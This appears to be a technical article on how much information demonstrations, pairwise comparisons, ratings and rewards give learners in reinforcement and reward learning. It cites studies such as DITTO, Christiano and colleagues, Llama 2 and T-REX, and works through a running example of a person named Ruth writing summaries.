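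Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 maths problems. The model made 32 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for a correct answer. At one bit per attempt, the whole training process supplied at most

$$10{,}000 \times 32 = 320{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

or 40 kilobytes. If so little information goes in, a very small change to the model should be able to hold it. The researchers tested this with LoRA, a method that leaves the model's weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. To change a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights directly, a learner has to adjust nearly 17 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter describes the change as the product of one column and one row, which takes 8,192 numbers. For the whole model, it has about 3 million parameters. The article cites earlier research in which neural networks stored about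 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold around 6 million bits, nearly 20 times what the training could have supplied. If a teacher had instead written 320,000 solutions of 1,000 tokens each, at one bit per token, they would have contained about 50 times more than the adapter could hold.

In reinforcement learning, the rank-1 adapters did as well as training all the weights, both on these problems and on a set of grade-school ones. In supervised training on larger datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, apparently because they had reached the limit of their capacity.

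These two results fit the argument, but they don't measure how much the model learned. An adapter with room for 6 million bits could probably have learned a million, so success at rank 1 doesn't confirm the figure of 320,000. The researchers always gave one reward per attempt, so the experiments don't test whether more detailed rewards would have needed a larger adapter. The rewards also came from checking answers to maths problems, not from human judgments.

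In a reply to the argument, collected in the post *sft v rl* (2025), Susan Zhang pointed out that $O(1)$ follows from giving a single yes-or-no reward for a whole sequence. Rewards for intermediate steps or single tokens would let the information grow with the sequence's length. Thinking Machines concedes a similar point and adds that an algorithm that also learned to predict its observations might get far more information from each episode.

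In another reply in the same post, Rishabh Agarwal objected that a reward confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than one confirming a one-in-ten solution. This is right in bits, since the first success gives about 20 bits and the second about 3.3. But the first success takes about a million attempts, and the average over all attempts is only 0.00002 bits each, compared with 0.47 for the one-in-ten solution. A model that never succeeds gets no information at all, which is one reason reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already do some of the task.

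### What the bits are about

One bit per token is also an upper limit. Thinking Machines derives it from the log-loss of language models, which is usually around 1 bit per token, and notes that the total loss over a first pass through a dataset is an upper limit on the information needed to memorise it. By that measure, Ruth's 40-token summary contains about 40 bits, because the model can already predict most of the 624 bits. Some of those 40 bits may help the model memorise her summary without helping it summarise the next post.

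These counts are rough. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of capacity for each token of its training data, assuming a trillion parameters of about 30 bits each and 10 trillion tokens. Using the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines cites would lower the estimate to 0.2 bits per token.

Information gain measures only what the learner can infer from a summary about Ruth's wishes. It excludes the uncertainty about her exact words that would remain even if the learner knew her reward function. She might write "argued with" or "had an argument with", and start with the sister or with the wedding. Suppose these choices account for 36 of the 40 bits. The learner then gains 4 bits about what she wants, as much as from 4 perfect comparisons or about 11 comparisons at 0.35 bits each, the limit implied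 by the labellers' agreement in the Reddit study. The 36 is invented, but some such number has to be subtracted from the token-based total.

If the summaries in the Reddit study averaged 40 tokens, the 123,169 demonstrations contained about 4.9 million bits by the token count. The 64,832 comparisons contained at most about 23,000 bits, so the demonstrations contained over 200 times as many. If only 4 of every 40 bits in the demonstrations concerned what people wanted, the ratio falls to about 20. The million practice episodes in a training run add nothing to the comparison total, because no person judged them.

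A model that doesn't yet know English needs the 36 bits about wording more than the other 4. After pretraining, it can already write fluently in thousands of ways, and the remaining task is closer to picking one of them. Even picking one out of a million takes only about 20 bits, provided each bit rules out half of the remaining options.

This may be why reinforcement learning works well on language models despite how little information each episode provides. A reward for a correct answer depends only on whether the answer was correct. Imitation corrects the model on every token of a worked solution, but most of those tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right, so much of what the model learns is noise as far as the task is concerned. By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning should be slow for a program that starts with no training. It was slow for early programs that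 learned Atari games, which had to learn even how to interpret the screen from the score. The explanation is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements of signal or noise.

### Is a longer demonstration worth more?

A demonstration ten times as long doesn't necessarily give the learner ten times as much information. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain why in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The steps of a demonstration depend on one another, so a long one isn't equivalent to many separate examples. This dependence can make the extra length useless even if the learner has only two candidate policies to tell apart.

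For example, suppose the two policies differ only on posts that describe a crime, which are one in a thousand. A single bit is enough to tell which policy Ruth follows, but 999 out of 1,000 summaries don't contain that bit, however long they are.

Researchers used to worry that length did active harm. *Behaviour cloning* is the simplest form of imitation, in which the learner copies the expert's choice in each situation. If it steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge of the road, where the expert never drove and the learner has no examples, so its next mistake is likely to be worse. Earlier analyses allowed for this with a bound on the *shortfall*, the difference between the expert's average total reward and the learner's. For a task of $H$ steps, with $n$ demonstrations, a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and a total reward of at most $R$, the bound was roughly

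$$\frac{R H \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

If each step can earn up to one unit of reward, $R$ equals $H$, and the bound grows with the square of the length.

Foster and colleagues prove that the factor $H$ disappears if the learner minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each of the expert's actions, as language models do when they imitate text. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall is then at most

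$$\frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Adding up these losses over all steps gives the loss for the whole path, so a low total means that the learner will probably reproduce the path from start to finish. Up to their first disagreement, the learner and the expert are in the same situations, which makes the chance of a disagreement the same whichever of them is acting. And no disagreement can cost more than $R$, however early it comes.

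The guarantee holds only if the expert's policy is among the candidates and $\log|\Pi|$ does not grow with the length of the task. The second condition usually means that the same parameters govern every step, as in a language model. If the learner has a separate rule for each step, the factor $H$ returns. If reward is available at every step, $R$ itself grows with length, so the shortfall grows in proportion to $H$, though no longer to $H^2$.

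In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues varied the length of the task and rescaled the reward to match. The learner's shortfall stayed the same or fell slightly as the task got longer. Length also made little difference in language generation, but those results were less clear. The robot and game experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so their demonstrations didn't have the inconsistencies of a human's.

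A common remedy for compounding errors is to let the learner act, ask the expert what they would have done at each point, retrain and repeat. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, this can't improve on the guarantee for cloning without further assumptions about the candidate policies, so the expert could supply every demonstration in a single round. They add that interaction may still help in practice, for instance when none of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly.

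Any guarantee from demonstrations also requires the learner to work in the environment where the expert demonstrated. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that even infinitely many demonstrations guarantee nothing if a new environment leads to different situations. For example, a car that has learned only on dry roads could do anything on ice. Their method lets the learner stop when policies that fit the demonstrations would take different actions next. To choose which policies to check, the method also needs recordings of the situations an expert meets in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there.

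### What 1/ε and 1/ε² mean in numbers

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest shortfall we will accept. For a perfectly predictable expert, the number of demonstrations the guarantee requires grows as $1/\varepsilon$. For an expert whose choices vary at random, it can grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. If 100 demonstrations are enough for a shortfall of 0.1 in both cases, then at these rates a shortfall of 0.01 takes 1,000 demonstrations from the first expert and 10,000 from the second.

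With the predictable expert, the learner errs only in situations it hasn't seen yet, which make up about $1/n$ of the total after $n$ demonstrations. With the variable expert, the learner has to estimate averages from noisy examples, and the error in an average falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) collects earlier results from several kinds of task, and they show the same split. For variable experts, the best general guarantees grow as $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the expert's total reward, and proofs show that no method can avoid this. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ is 2,500 for a standard deviation of 0.5. For a standard deviation of 0.1 it is 100, which equals $1/\varepsilon$. An expert with fairly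 steady results is therefore almost as useful as a perfectly predictable one.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) gives a simple case in which the slow rate is unavoidable. There is one question with two possible answers, and the demonstrator gives the right one with probability $1/2 + 2\varepsilon$, which is 52% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. To match the demonstrator within 0.01, the learner has to find out which answer is more common. It takes about 2,400 demonstrations for the majority answer to be right 97.5% of the time. Each demonstration provides about a thousandth of a bit, no more information than a comparison that is right 52% of the time.

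Much of the difference between the $1/\varepsilon$ rate for demonstrations and the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate for comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model comes from how much noise the theorems assume, so these rates don't show that demonstrations are faster by nature. The demonstration rate assumes an expert who never varies, while the comparison rate assumes a judge who often does. With perfect answers and well-chosen questions, comparisons narrow down a single weight even faster than $1/\varepsilon$, since each one halves the remaining range.

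### When many answers are right

The guarantee of Foster and colleagues holds only if one of the candidate policies matches the expert's behaviour exactly, including how often the expert uses each wording. This is a strong requirement for a model of Ruth. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, note that a maths problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in how they are written. They assume only that the learner's candidate reward functions include the right one, and make no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses among good answers.

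Under this weaker assumption, ordinary imitation can fail. Suppose there are two candidates, and only short summaries are acceptable under the first, while both short and long ones are acceptable under the second. The first is correct, so all of Ruth's summaries are short, but they fit the second equally well. A policy that copies her summary for each post in her demonstrations and writes a long one for every new post gives the demonstrations the highest possible likelihood, but all its summaries of new posts are unacceptable.

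Joshi and colleagues propose a method that starts by giving every candidate reward function the same weight. For each new post, it does the following:

1. The learner writes the summary that the largest total weight of candidates would accept.
2. Ruth then supplies her own summary, without commenting on the learner's.
3. The learner discards every candidate that would reject Ruth's summary.
4. It doubles the weight of every remaining candidate that would have rejected its own.

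In the example, both candidates accept a short summary and only one accepts a long one, so the learner writes short summaries from the start. In general, the total weight never rises, because step 3 removes at least as much as step 4 adds. The correct candidate's weight doubles with each mistake but can't exceed the total, so the learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes with $N$ candidates. For candidates that differ in ten weights with 100 possible values each, the limit is 66 mistakes, which matches the 66 bits needed to identify those weights. The number of acceptable wordings doesn't affect this limit.

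The method is hard to use as it stands because it has to store a weight for each candidate, and this example has $10^{20}$ candidates. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a practical version could compete with ordinary fine-tuning.

The slow rate can be avoided if the learner may return two answers and only the better one counts. On the two-answer question that otherwise makes the slow rate unavoidable, the learner can then return both answers and doesn't need to know which one the demonstrator favours. Chakraborty and Ma prove that two answers are enough to bring the rate down from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ for any demonstrator, however poor. With $k$ answers, the part of the guarantee that depends on the number of candidates also shrinks, from $\log N$ to $\log N / \log k$.

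For the ten weights, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the two papers' guarantees give these numbers of demonstrations.

| Method and demonstrator | Shortfall of 0.1 | Shortfall of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, demonstrator always right (Joshi and colleagues) | 7,800 | 78,000 |
| One answer, any demonstrator (Joshi and colleagues) | 950,000 | 94 million |
| Best of two answers, any demonstrator (Chakraborty and Ma) | 2,100 | 21,000 |
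| Best of ten answers, any demonstrator (Chakraborty and Ma) | 700 | 7,000 |

Each figure is guaranteed to be enough under the theorem's assumptions, but real tasks may need far fewer. The constants depend on the details of the proofs, so the growth from one column to the next is more meaningful than the differences between rows. The gain from using ten answers instead of two also assumes that one reward function, fixed in advance, measures how good the answers are. Chakraborty and Ma show that the advantage of using more than two can disappear if the learner has to do well under every candidate reward function at once.

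Letting the learner return several answers sets an easier standard, because its best attempt is compared with a single attempt by the demonstrator. Someone or something also has to find the best answer. For code, a program can do this by running tests on each version. For summaries, Ruth would have to read both and pick one, so she would be making a comparison every time she used the system.

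## How large is the gap when it is measured?

The estimates so far come mostly from formulas. Measuring the gap directly means teaching a system the same thing twice, once from demonstrations and once from judgements, and counting how many of each it takes. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) tried this with one person's writing, and a language model learned more from 4 demonstrations than from 500 comparisons.

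### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

The demonstrations went into a method called DITTO, which turns each one into many comparisons. The model first trains briefly to imitate the demonstrations. It then writes several replies to each prompt, and DITTO assumes the person's text is better than all of them. The model trains on these assumed comparisons with DPO, writes new replies and repeats the process. With ten replies per prompt, 4 demonstrations yield 40 new comparisons in each cycle without taking any more of the person's time.

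For the other half of the test, one of the paper's authors wrote the demonstrations and also labelled 500 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on these comparisons using DPO. They tried two sources for the pairs:

- When the original model wrote both outputs, 500 comparisons brought it no closer to the DITTO model.
- When a copy that had already imitated the 4 demonstrations wrote them, the comparisons helped, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO.

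Dividing 500 by 4 gives at least 125 comparisons per demonstration. The experiment sets no upper limit, because the comparisons never caught up.

The original model's pairs probably failed because neither output resembled what the person would have written. Suppose Ruth writes clipped, informal summaries, and both of the model's summaries begin "The author describes a situation in which". She can pick the less stuffy one, but the learner finds out only which of two wrong styles is closer to hers, whereas a summary she wrote herself would give it an example of the right style.

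The copy's pairs don't cleanly test demonstrations against comparisons, because the learner had the 4 demonstrations in both cases and then trained on either 500 human comparisons or DITTO's automatic ones. Only the original model's pairs set comparisons alone against demonstrations, and even there part of the advantage came from DITTO's method rather than from the demonstrations themselves. In a separate study, 16 people each gave 4 demonstrations and then chose between emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its match-ups, and plain imitation won 55.5%.

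The figure of 125 is also imprecise. Each win rate is based on 20 pairs of outputs, and a model as good as DITTO's could easily win between 6 and 14 of them. The only annotator had helped to design the method. Personal style also suits demonstrations well, since a few paragraphs of someone's writing contain many examples of it.

The rate would also not stay at 125 as demonstrations accumulated. In tests on texts by other writers, DITTO's win rate was 5% higher with two demonstrations than with one, 11.9% higher with three, and 15.4% higher with seven. The last four demonstrations together therefore added less than the third did alone.

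### When has a robot seen enough?

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a test that lets a robot determine when it has enough demonstrations. *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards* (Larian, Belsare and colleagues) extends the test to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, where an emergency stop means a person halts the robot partway through a route.

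The test measures how much reward the robot's policy loses, relative to a policy that acts at random:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{robot}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $V$ is the average total reward of a policy. A loss of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and a loss of 1 means it does no better than chance. The robot can't compute its loss directly because it doesn't know the true reward function. Instead, it draws many reward functions that fit the feedback so far, computes its loss under each, and takes a value that 95% of the losses stay below. Once that value falls below a chosen threshold, the robot stops asking for feedback.

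Larian and colleagues ran the test in a small simulated grid and averaged the results over 20 runs. After 4 demonstrations, the bound on the loss was close to zero. With up to 40 comparisons, it fell at first and then levelled off above zero. The gap was therefore more than 10 to 1, again with no upper limit. Corrections lowered the bound faster than comparisons did, while emergency stops made it fluctuate without settling.

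Some of this gap comes from the study's design. The robot took whatever pairs it was given, so it probably received many comparisons whose answers it could have predicted. Its model of demonstrations also treats every step of a route as a separate choice among all the available actions, so one demonstration contains many answers.

The robot was also worse at recognising when it had enough comparisons than when it had enough demonstrations, so a robot learning from comparisons may go on asking for rounds it doesn't need. Larian and colleagues scored its decisions to stop with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both stopping too early and failing to stop. The robot scored 0.89 with demonstrations, 0.20 with comparisons, 0.14 with corrections and 0.05 with emergency stops. The order of these scores is more informative than their size, because they are averages over thresholds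 from 0.1 to 1.5, and a threshold above 1 accepts a policy worse than chance.

### Ten thousand of each

At equal numbers, demonstrations don't always win. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, gave learners 10,000 pieces of feedback of one type at a time and compared the policies that resulted. They used six types:

- ratings from 1 to 10;
- comparisons;
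- demonstrations;
- corrections;
- descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations and actions;
- comparisons between two such groups.

Programs generated all the feedback, using either the true reward function or policies that other programs had already learned. The ten tasks included controlling simulated walking robots, moving a robot arm and driving on a motorway. For each task, the researchers built five separate datasets from clips of up to 50 steps.

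Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. The two kinds of descriptive feedback usually gave the best policies, though people would find them hard to provide. Demonstrations worked best in Swimmer, where a simulated robot learns to swim. In three tasks, some types of feedback produced policies as good as the experts that the feedback came from. In other tasks, including Swimmer, the learners did much worse than they would have with the true reward function.

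Demonstrations did not win everywhere, even though they carry the most bits, so the number of bits alone does not decide the result. Ten thousand comparisons carry at most 10,000 bits, and the same number of ten-point ratings carry at most about 33,000. Ten thousand demonstrations of 50 steps each contain half a million actions.

One likely reason the demonstrations didn't win is that 10,000 answers were more than some of these tasks needed. Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks with 700 comparisons each. Another reason is that Metz and colleagues trained the reward model to prefer each demonstration to a clip of random behaviour, so each demonstration served as the winner of one very easy comparison. This teaches the model that expert behaviour is better than random behaviour, but makes little use of the fact that the expert also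 passed over many alternatives that were better than random.

The experiment therefore compares quality at a fixed number of answers. It doesn't show how many answers of each type a learner would need to reach the same quality, and those numbers could still differ widely.

Christiano and colleagues ran a similar test of ratings. They replaced each comparison with the exact total reward of a clip, in effect a perfect rating. On the robot tasks, the learner did much better with comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the scale of the rewards, which varied so much that the exact numbers were hard to predict. On Atari games, where they reduced the rewards roughly to their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. More information per answer reduces the number of answers needed only if the learner can use that information.

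### A good policy or an accurate reward function?

Larian and colleagues also found a case in which comparisons were more informative than demonstrations. They used a grid of six cells and a reward function with two weights, and measured the range of weights that each kind of feedback left possible. Comparisons left the smallest range, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

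This result compares learning from 3 million comparisons with learning from demonstrations of the best route from each of five cells. But enough comparisons can teach a learner more than demonstrations in other settings too, because they can show which of two poor routes is worse, which a demonstration doesn't. A learner that has seen every possible comparison gains nothing from a demonstration.

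A robot that only has to reach its goal doesn't need that ranking, so four demonstrations can be enough for it. In the earlier grid experiment, whether corrections or comparisons did better also depended on what was measured. Corrections gave better policies, but comparisons reduced uncertainty about the reward function faster.

Metz and colleagues saw the same split when training a simulated humanoid to walk. The reward model fitted to demonstrations agreed poorly with the true reward function, yet a policy trained with it performed nearly as well as the expert. Studies can therefore report different gaps from the same feedback, depending on whether they measure the reward model's accuracy or the policy's performance.

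### Simulated answers and human ones

The grid and robot experiments used simulated people, who are more consistent than real ones. Christiano and colleagues ran their tasks with both real and simulated people, so their results give a rough idea of how much to correct for this. On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as perfect simulated ones to equally efficient. On Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons often did about as well as 3,300 perfect simulated ones, which is 40% fewer. The human results came from a single run per task, and uneven labelling may have contributed to the difference.

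Human labellers sometimes did better than the simulation. In a task with a four-legged robot, the researchers asked labellers to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which helped it learn. In the driving game Enduro, a policy rarely passes another car by chance, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. Labellers favoured any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their feedback beat one trained on the score with the same algorithm.

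Doubling a simulated count of comparisons is thus a reasonable allowance for human error in tasks like these. A fair measure of the gap would also allow for error in demonstrations, because those in the grid came from a simulated person and those in the study by Metz and colleagues came from trained programs. A human steering a robot with a joystick would make different kinds of mistakes, and these experiments don't measure how much extra feedback those mistakes would require.

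### From answers to hours

A gap of 125 to 1 in answers isn't a gap of 125 to 1 in effort, because a comparison takes less time than a demonstration. If $n_C$ comparisons take $t_C$ each and $n_D$ demonstrations take $t_D$ each, the ratio of human time is

$$\frac{n_C}{n_D} \times \frac{t_C}{t_D}$$

Shaikh and colleagues don't report how long the 4 demonstrations or the 500 comparisons took, but a demonstration would have to take 125 times as long as a comparison, on average, for the two sets to take the same total time.

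| Time per comparison | Time for 500 comparisons | Time per demonstration at which 4 cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 4 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 1 minute | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes |

Reading and comparing two emails takes more than 4 seconds. If a comparison takes 30 seconds and an email takes 10 minutes to write, the 500 comparisons take just over 4 hours and the 4 emails take 40 minutes. There are 125 times as many comparisons as demonstrations, but they take only about 6 times as long in total. The demonstrations may have taken even less time in the study with 16 people, who could start from a draft by the language model GPT-4 and typically changed nearly half of it.

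Christiano and colleagues recorded 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons for a robot task took between 35 minutes and an hour. The 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game would take 4.6 hours at 3 seconds each and 7.6 hours at 5. The researchers report a maximum of 5 hours, which suggests that the Atari comparisons took closer to 3 seconds each. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing time.

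These answers were quick because the clips lasted only 1 or 2 seconds, whereas people in earlier work by Akrour and others compared whole attempts. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that work, but used less than ten times as much human time. Counting only the answers would greatly overstate how demanding their method was.

Even shorter clips would not have helped. People needed a while to understand a very short clip, and the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length only above a certain length. Longer clips gave the learner more information per answer but less per frame. The researchers therefore chose roughly the shortest clips for which time was proportional to length. When they tried single frames instead, they found they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

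### What developers bought

The ratio of judgements to demonstrations has varied widely between developers of language models. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, reports about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 prompts for which labellers ranked 4 to 9 replies. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 reports 27,540 demonstrations and about 1.4 million comparisons collected by the company.

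| | Demonstrations | Judgements | Judgements per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 123,169 | 64,832 comparisons | 0.5 |
| InstructGPT | about 13,000 | about 33,000 rankings | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 | 27,540 | about 1.4 million comparisons | 51 |

The InstructGPT figure depends on what counts as one judgement. A ranking of 4 replies contains 6 pairs and a ranking of 9 contains 36, so the 33,000 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, or 15 to 91 per demonstration. But the pairs within a ranking aren't independent. If Ruth puts A above B and B above C, it follows that she puts A above C, so the third pair adds no information.

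Counting hours instead of answers changes the Llama 2 ratio even more. If a comparison took 1 minute and a demonstration took 30, the comparisons would have used about 23,600 hours and the demonstrations about 13,800. The ratio of comparisons to demonstrations would fall from 51 to 1.7. Both durations are guesses, but the ratio of 51 is a poor measure of how the company's annotators spent their time.

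None of these ratios shows how much feedback the models needed. The demonstrations in the Reddit study were free, and in all three cases the comparisons improved a model that had already learned from demonstrations. To find out how much of each kind of feedback was necessary, a developer would have to repeat the training with less and less of it until the model became noticeably worse.

Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and moved more of its annotation effort to comparisons because the model's own replies were often as good as those its annotators wrote by hand. The number of bits per answer had little to do with the decision to stop.

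## When is a comparison worth more than another demonstration?

Once a person has demonstrated a task, another demonstration often repeats what the learner already knows, while a comparison can resolve uncertainty that remains after the first demonstration.

Suppose the robot that has to cross a grid knows that the rug is bad, but not how bad. It loses 1 point for every step, plus a penalty somewhere between 0 and 16 points for going on the rug. The path around the rug takes 4 extra steps, so if the person demonstrates that path, the penalty must be more than 4. A second demonstration in the same room would show the same path, so the robot would learn nothing from it.

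A comparison can include paths the person would never demonstrate. The robot could ask the person to choose between the path across the rug and a roundabout path with 10 extra steps. If the person prefers the roundabout path, the penalty is more than 10. Otherwise, it lies between 4 and 10. Either answer halves the remaining range, and two more comparisons can narrow it to a width of 1.5.

The robot could have learned the same thing from a demonstration in another room, where the way around takes 10 extra steps. So how soon comparisons become the better choice depends on how many different situations the person can demonstrate in.

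### A learner that picks the kind of feedback

Jeon and colleagues tested this by letting a simulated learner choose between demonstrations and comparisons at every step. They used eight grids of 25 by 25 coloured cells, four for learning and four for testing, each with 10 pairs of start and goal positions. The reward was a weighted sum of the cells' red, green and blue values, so the learner had to find three weights. The learner kept a list of every weighting that fitted the answers it had received. The answers contained no errors.

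Before each query, the learner calculated how many weightings would remain after the best available demonstration and after the best available comparison, then asked for whichever would leave fewer. It made 10 queries, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. They also ran versions of the learner that could ask for only one kind of feedback.

With demonstrations alone, the list shrank quickly and then levelled off, while with comparisons alone it shrank further but more slowly. The learner that could ask for both ended up with a shorter list than demonstrations alone could give, lost less reward on the test grids, and needed fewer queries to get there than with comparisons alone. Demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons later.

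The selection rule slightly favoured demonstrations because it scored them by the average number of weightings that would remain, but scored comparisons by the number that would remain after the less helpful answer. The two measures are equal when a comparison splits the list evenly, so this probably had little effect on well-chosen comparisons.

The experiment also counted every query equally, although demonstrations usually take longer. If a demonstration takes 10 minutes and a comparison takes 30 seconds, a person can answer 20 comparisons in the time of one demonstration. At 0.35 bits each, those comparisons provide 7 bits, so another demonstration is worth the time only if it provides more. Jeon and colleagues point out that a learner could account for such differences when choosing what to ask for, which would usually make it switch to comparisons sooner.

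### Reward functions that no demonstration can separate

Perfect demonstrators always show the best behaviour, so if two reward functions have the same best behaviour in every available situation, a learner can't tell them apart even with unlimited demonstrations. This ambiguity does no harm until the machine has to act in a new situation. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under each of several kinds of data, however much data the learner has.

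Jeon and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They started with a reward function that produced the right movement in two training scenes. Many of the 1,371 weightings they considered produced the same movements there, so further demonstrations in those scenes would not have ruled any of them out. But in two test scenes these weightings produced very different movements, some of which brought the arm too close to the person.

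The person gave two more answers, first improving one of the robot's movements and then comparing two others. Every weighting that remained produced the right movement in all four scenes.

Imperfect demonstrators can reveal more than perfect ones, for the same reason that inconsistent comparisons do. But the learner would need many demonstrations to measure how often these demonstrators show the second-best behaviour, whereas it can ask directly for a comparison between the best and second-best behaviours.

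### How reliably the person chooses

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that demonstrations aren't always the better way to start. They built a small environment in which a few parameters determine whether a demonstration or a comparison is more informative.

Suppose Ruth wants just one of four things from a summary: that it be shorter, longer, more formal or less formal. Each preference gives a possible reward function. For each one there is a single extreme summary, such as a very short one, and nine mild ones, such as slightly short ones, so there are 40 summaries in all. An extreme summary of the kind she wants earns 3 points and a mild one earns 2. An extreme summary of the opposite kind earns −3 and a mild one earns −2. Any summary that stands out only in the feature she doesn't care about earns 1.

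For a demonstration, Ruth chooses from all 40 summaries. For a comparison, the learner shows her two summaries at opposite extremes, such as a very short one and a very long one. If she chooses with the same reliability $\beta$ in both cases, the learner gains this much information on average.

| Reliability $\beta$ | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
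| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.50 |

The comparison gives at most half a bit, because half of the time it concerns the wrong feature and Ruth picks at random. A demonstration could give up to 2 bits. But when Ruth is unreliable, the summary she picks as a demonstration is nearly always mild, because there are so many mild ones, and a mild summary is weaker evidence of what she wants than an extreme one. The comparison avoids this problem by leaving out the mild summaries.

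The number of options and features matters too. Without the mild summaries, a demonstration would give 0.45 bits at $\beta = 0.5$, more than the comparison. With ten features instead of two, a comparison will probably concern the wrong one, and at $\beta = 1$ it gives 0.10 bits while a demonstration gives 0.17. With only one feature, the comparison always gives more information as long as there are mild summaries for it to leave out. In the example Ghosal and colleagues plotted, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations until $\beta$ reached about 1.

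They saw the same pattern in a simulated grid with four colours of tile. Demonstrations were most informative when the simulated person was reliable, but comparisons did better when the person was unreliable. They therefore argue against always starting with demonstrations.

A learner that chooses between kinds of feedback needs an estimate of $\beta$ for each, and overestimating it is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose Ruth picks an option worth 1 point less than the best one. The learner gives that choice a probability of at most $e^{-\beta}$ under her true reward function. This limit is 37% if the learner assumes a $\beta$ of 1, but less than 0.005% if it assumes 10. With a $\beta$ of 10, one such mistake can make the learner almost certain that the true reward function is wrong.

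Ghosal and colleagues also tried estimating $\beta$, a person's reliability, for seven people. Slippery controls made demonstrating difficult, while the comparisons were easy. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers estimated the person's $\beta$ from four functions and tested the learner on the fifth. Compared with assuming a $\beta$ of 1, using the estimates gave better results from demonstrations and made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The study was small, and the method requires people to give feedback based on reward functions that the researchers already know.

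### When people judge better than they perform

People who can't perform a task well give unreliable demonstrations, even when they know what they want. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), 15 people trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with 5 demonstrations given by keyboard, and once with 1 demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because they had worked about equally well with a simulated person.

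Real people, however, rated the robot that had learned from both kinds of feedback as significantly better at the task, and they preferred that system for future training. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot".

Lack of skill was only part of the cause. The robot that learned from demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases it had put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the robot in one test scene than in training. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied training scenes would have helped. Participants didn't find the system with comparisons any easier to use. The software took about 45 seconds to produce each pair, so 15 comparisons meant about 11 minutes of waiting.

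Even skilled demonstrators may not want a machine to copy them. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did. More demonstrations from these people would reinforce the wrong driving style in the learner. In a comparison, they judge the car's driving instead of demonstrating their own.

Comparisons can also help a learner surpass its demonstrators. A learner that treats its demonstrations as close to the best possible behaviour is unlikely to improve on them. Suppose people write summaries of 60, 50 and 40 words, and Ruth prefers the shorter one in every pair. A reward model fitted to her choices may score a 30-word summary even higher, although nobody wrote one. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method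 that extrapolates in this way from ranked demonstrations. On Atari games and simulated robots, its policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Extrapolation can go too far, for example if the model favours five-word summaries, but further comparisons can correct that.

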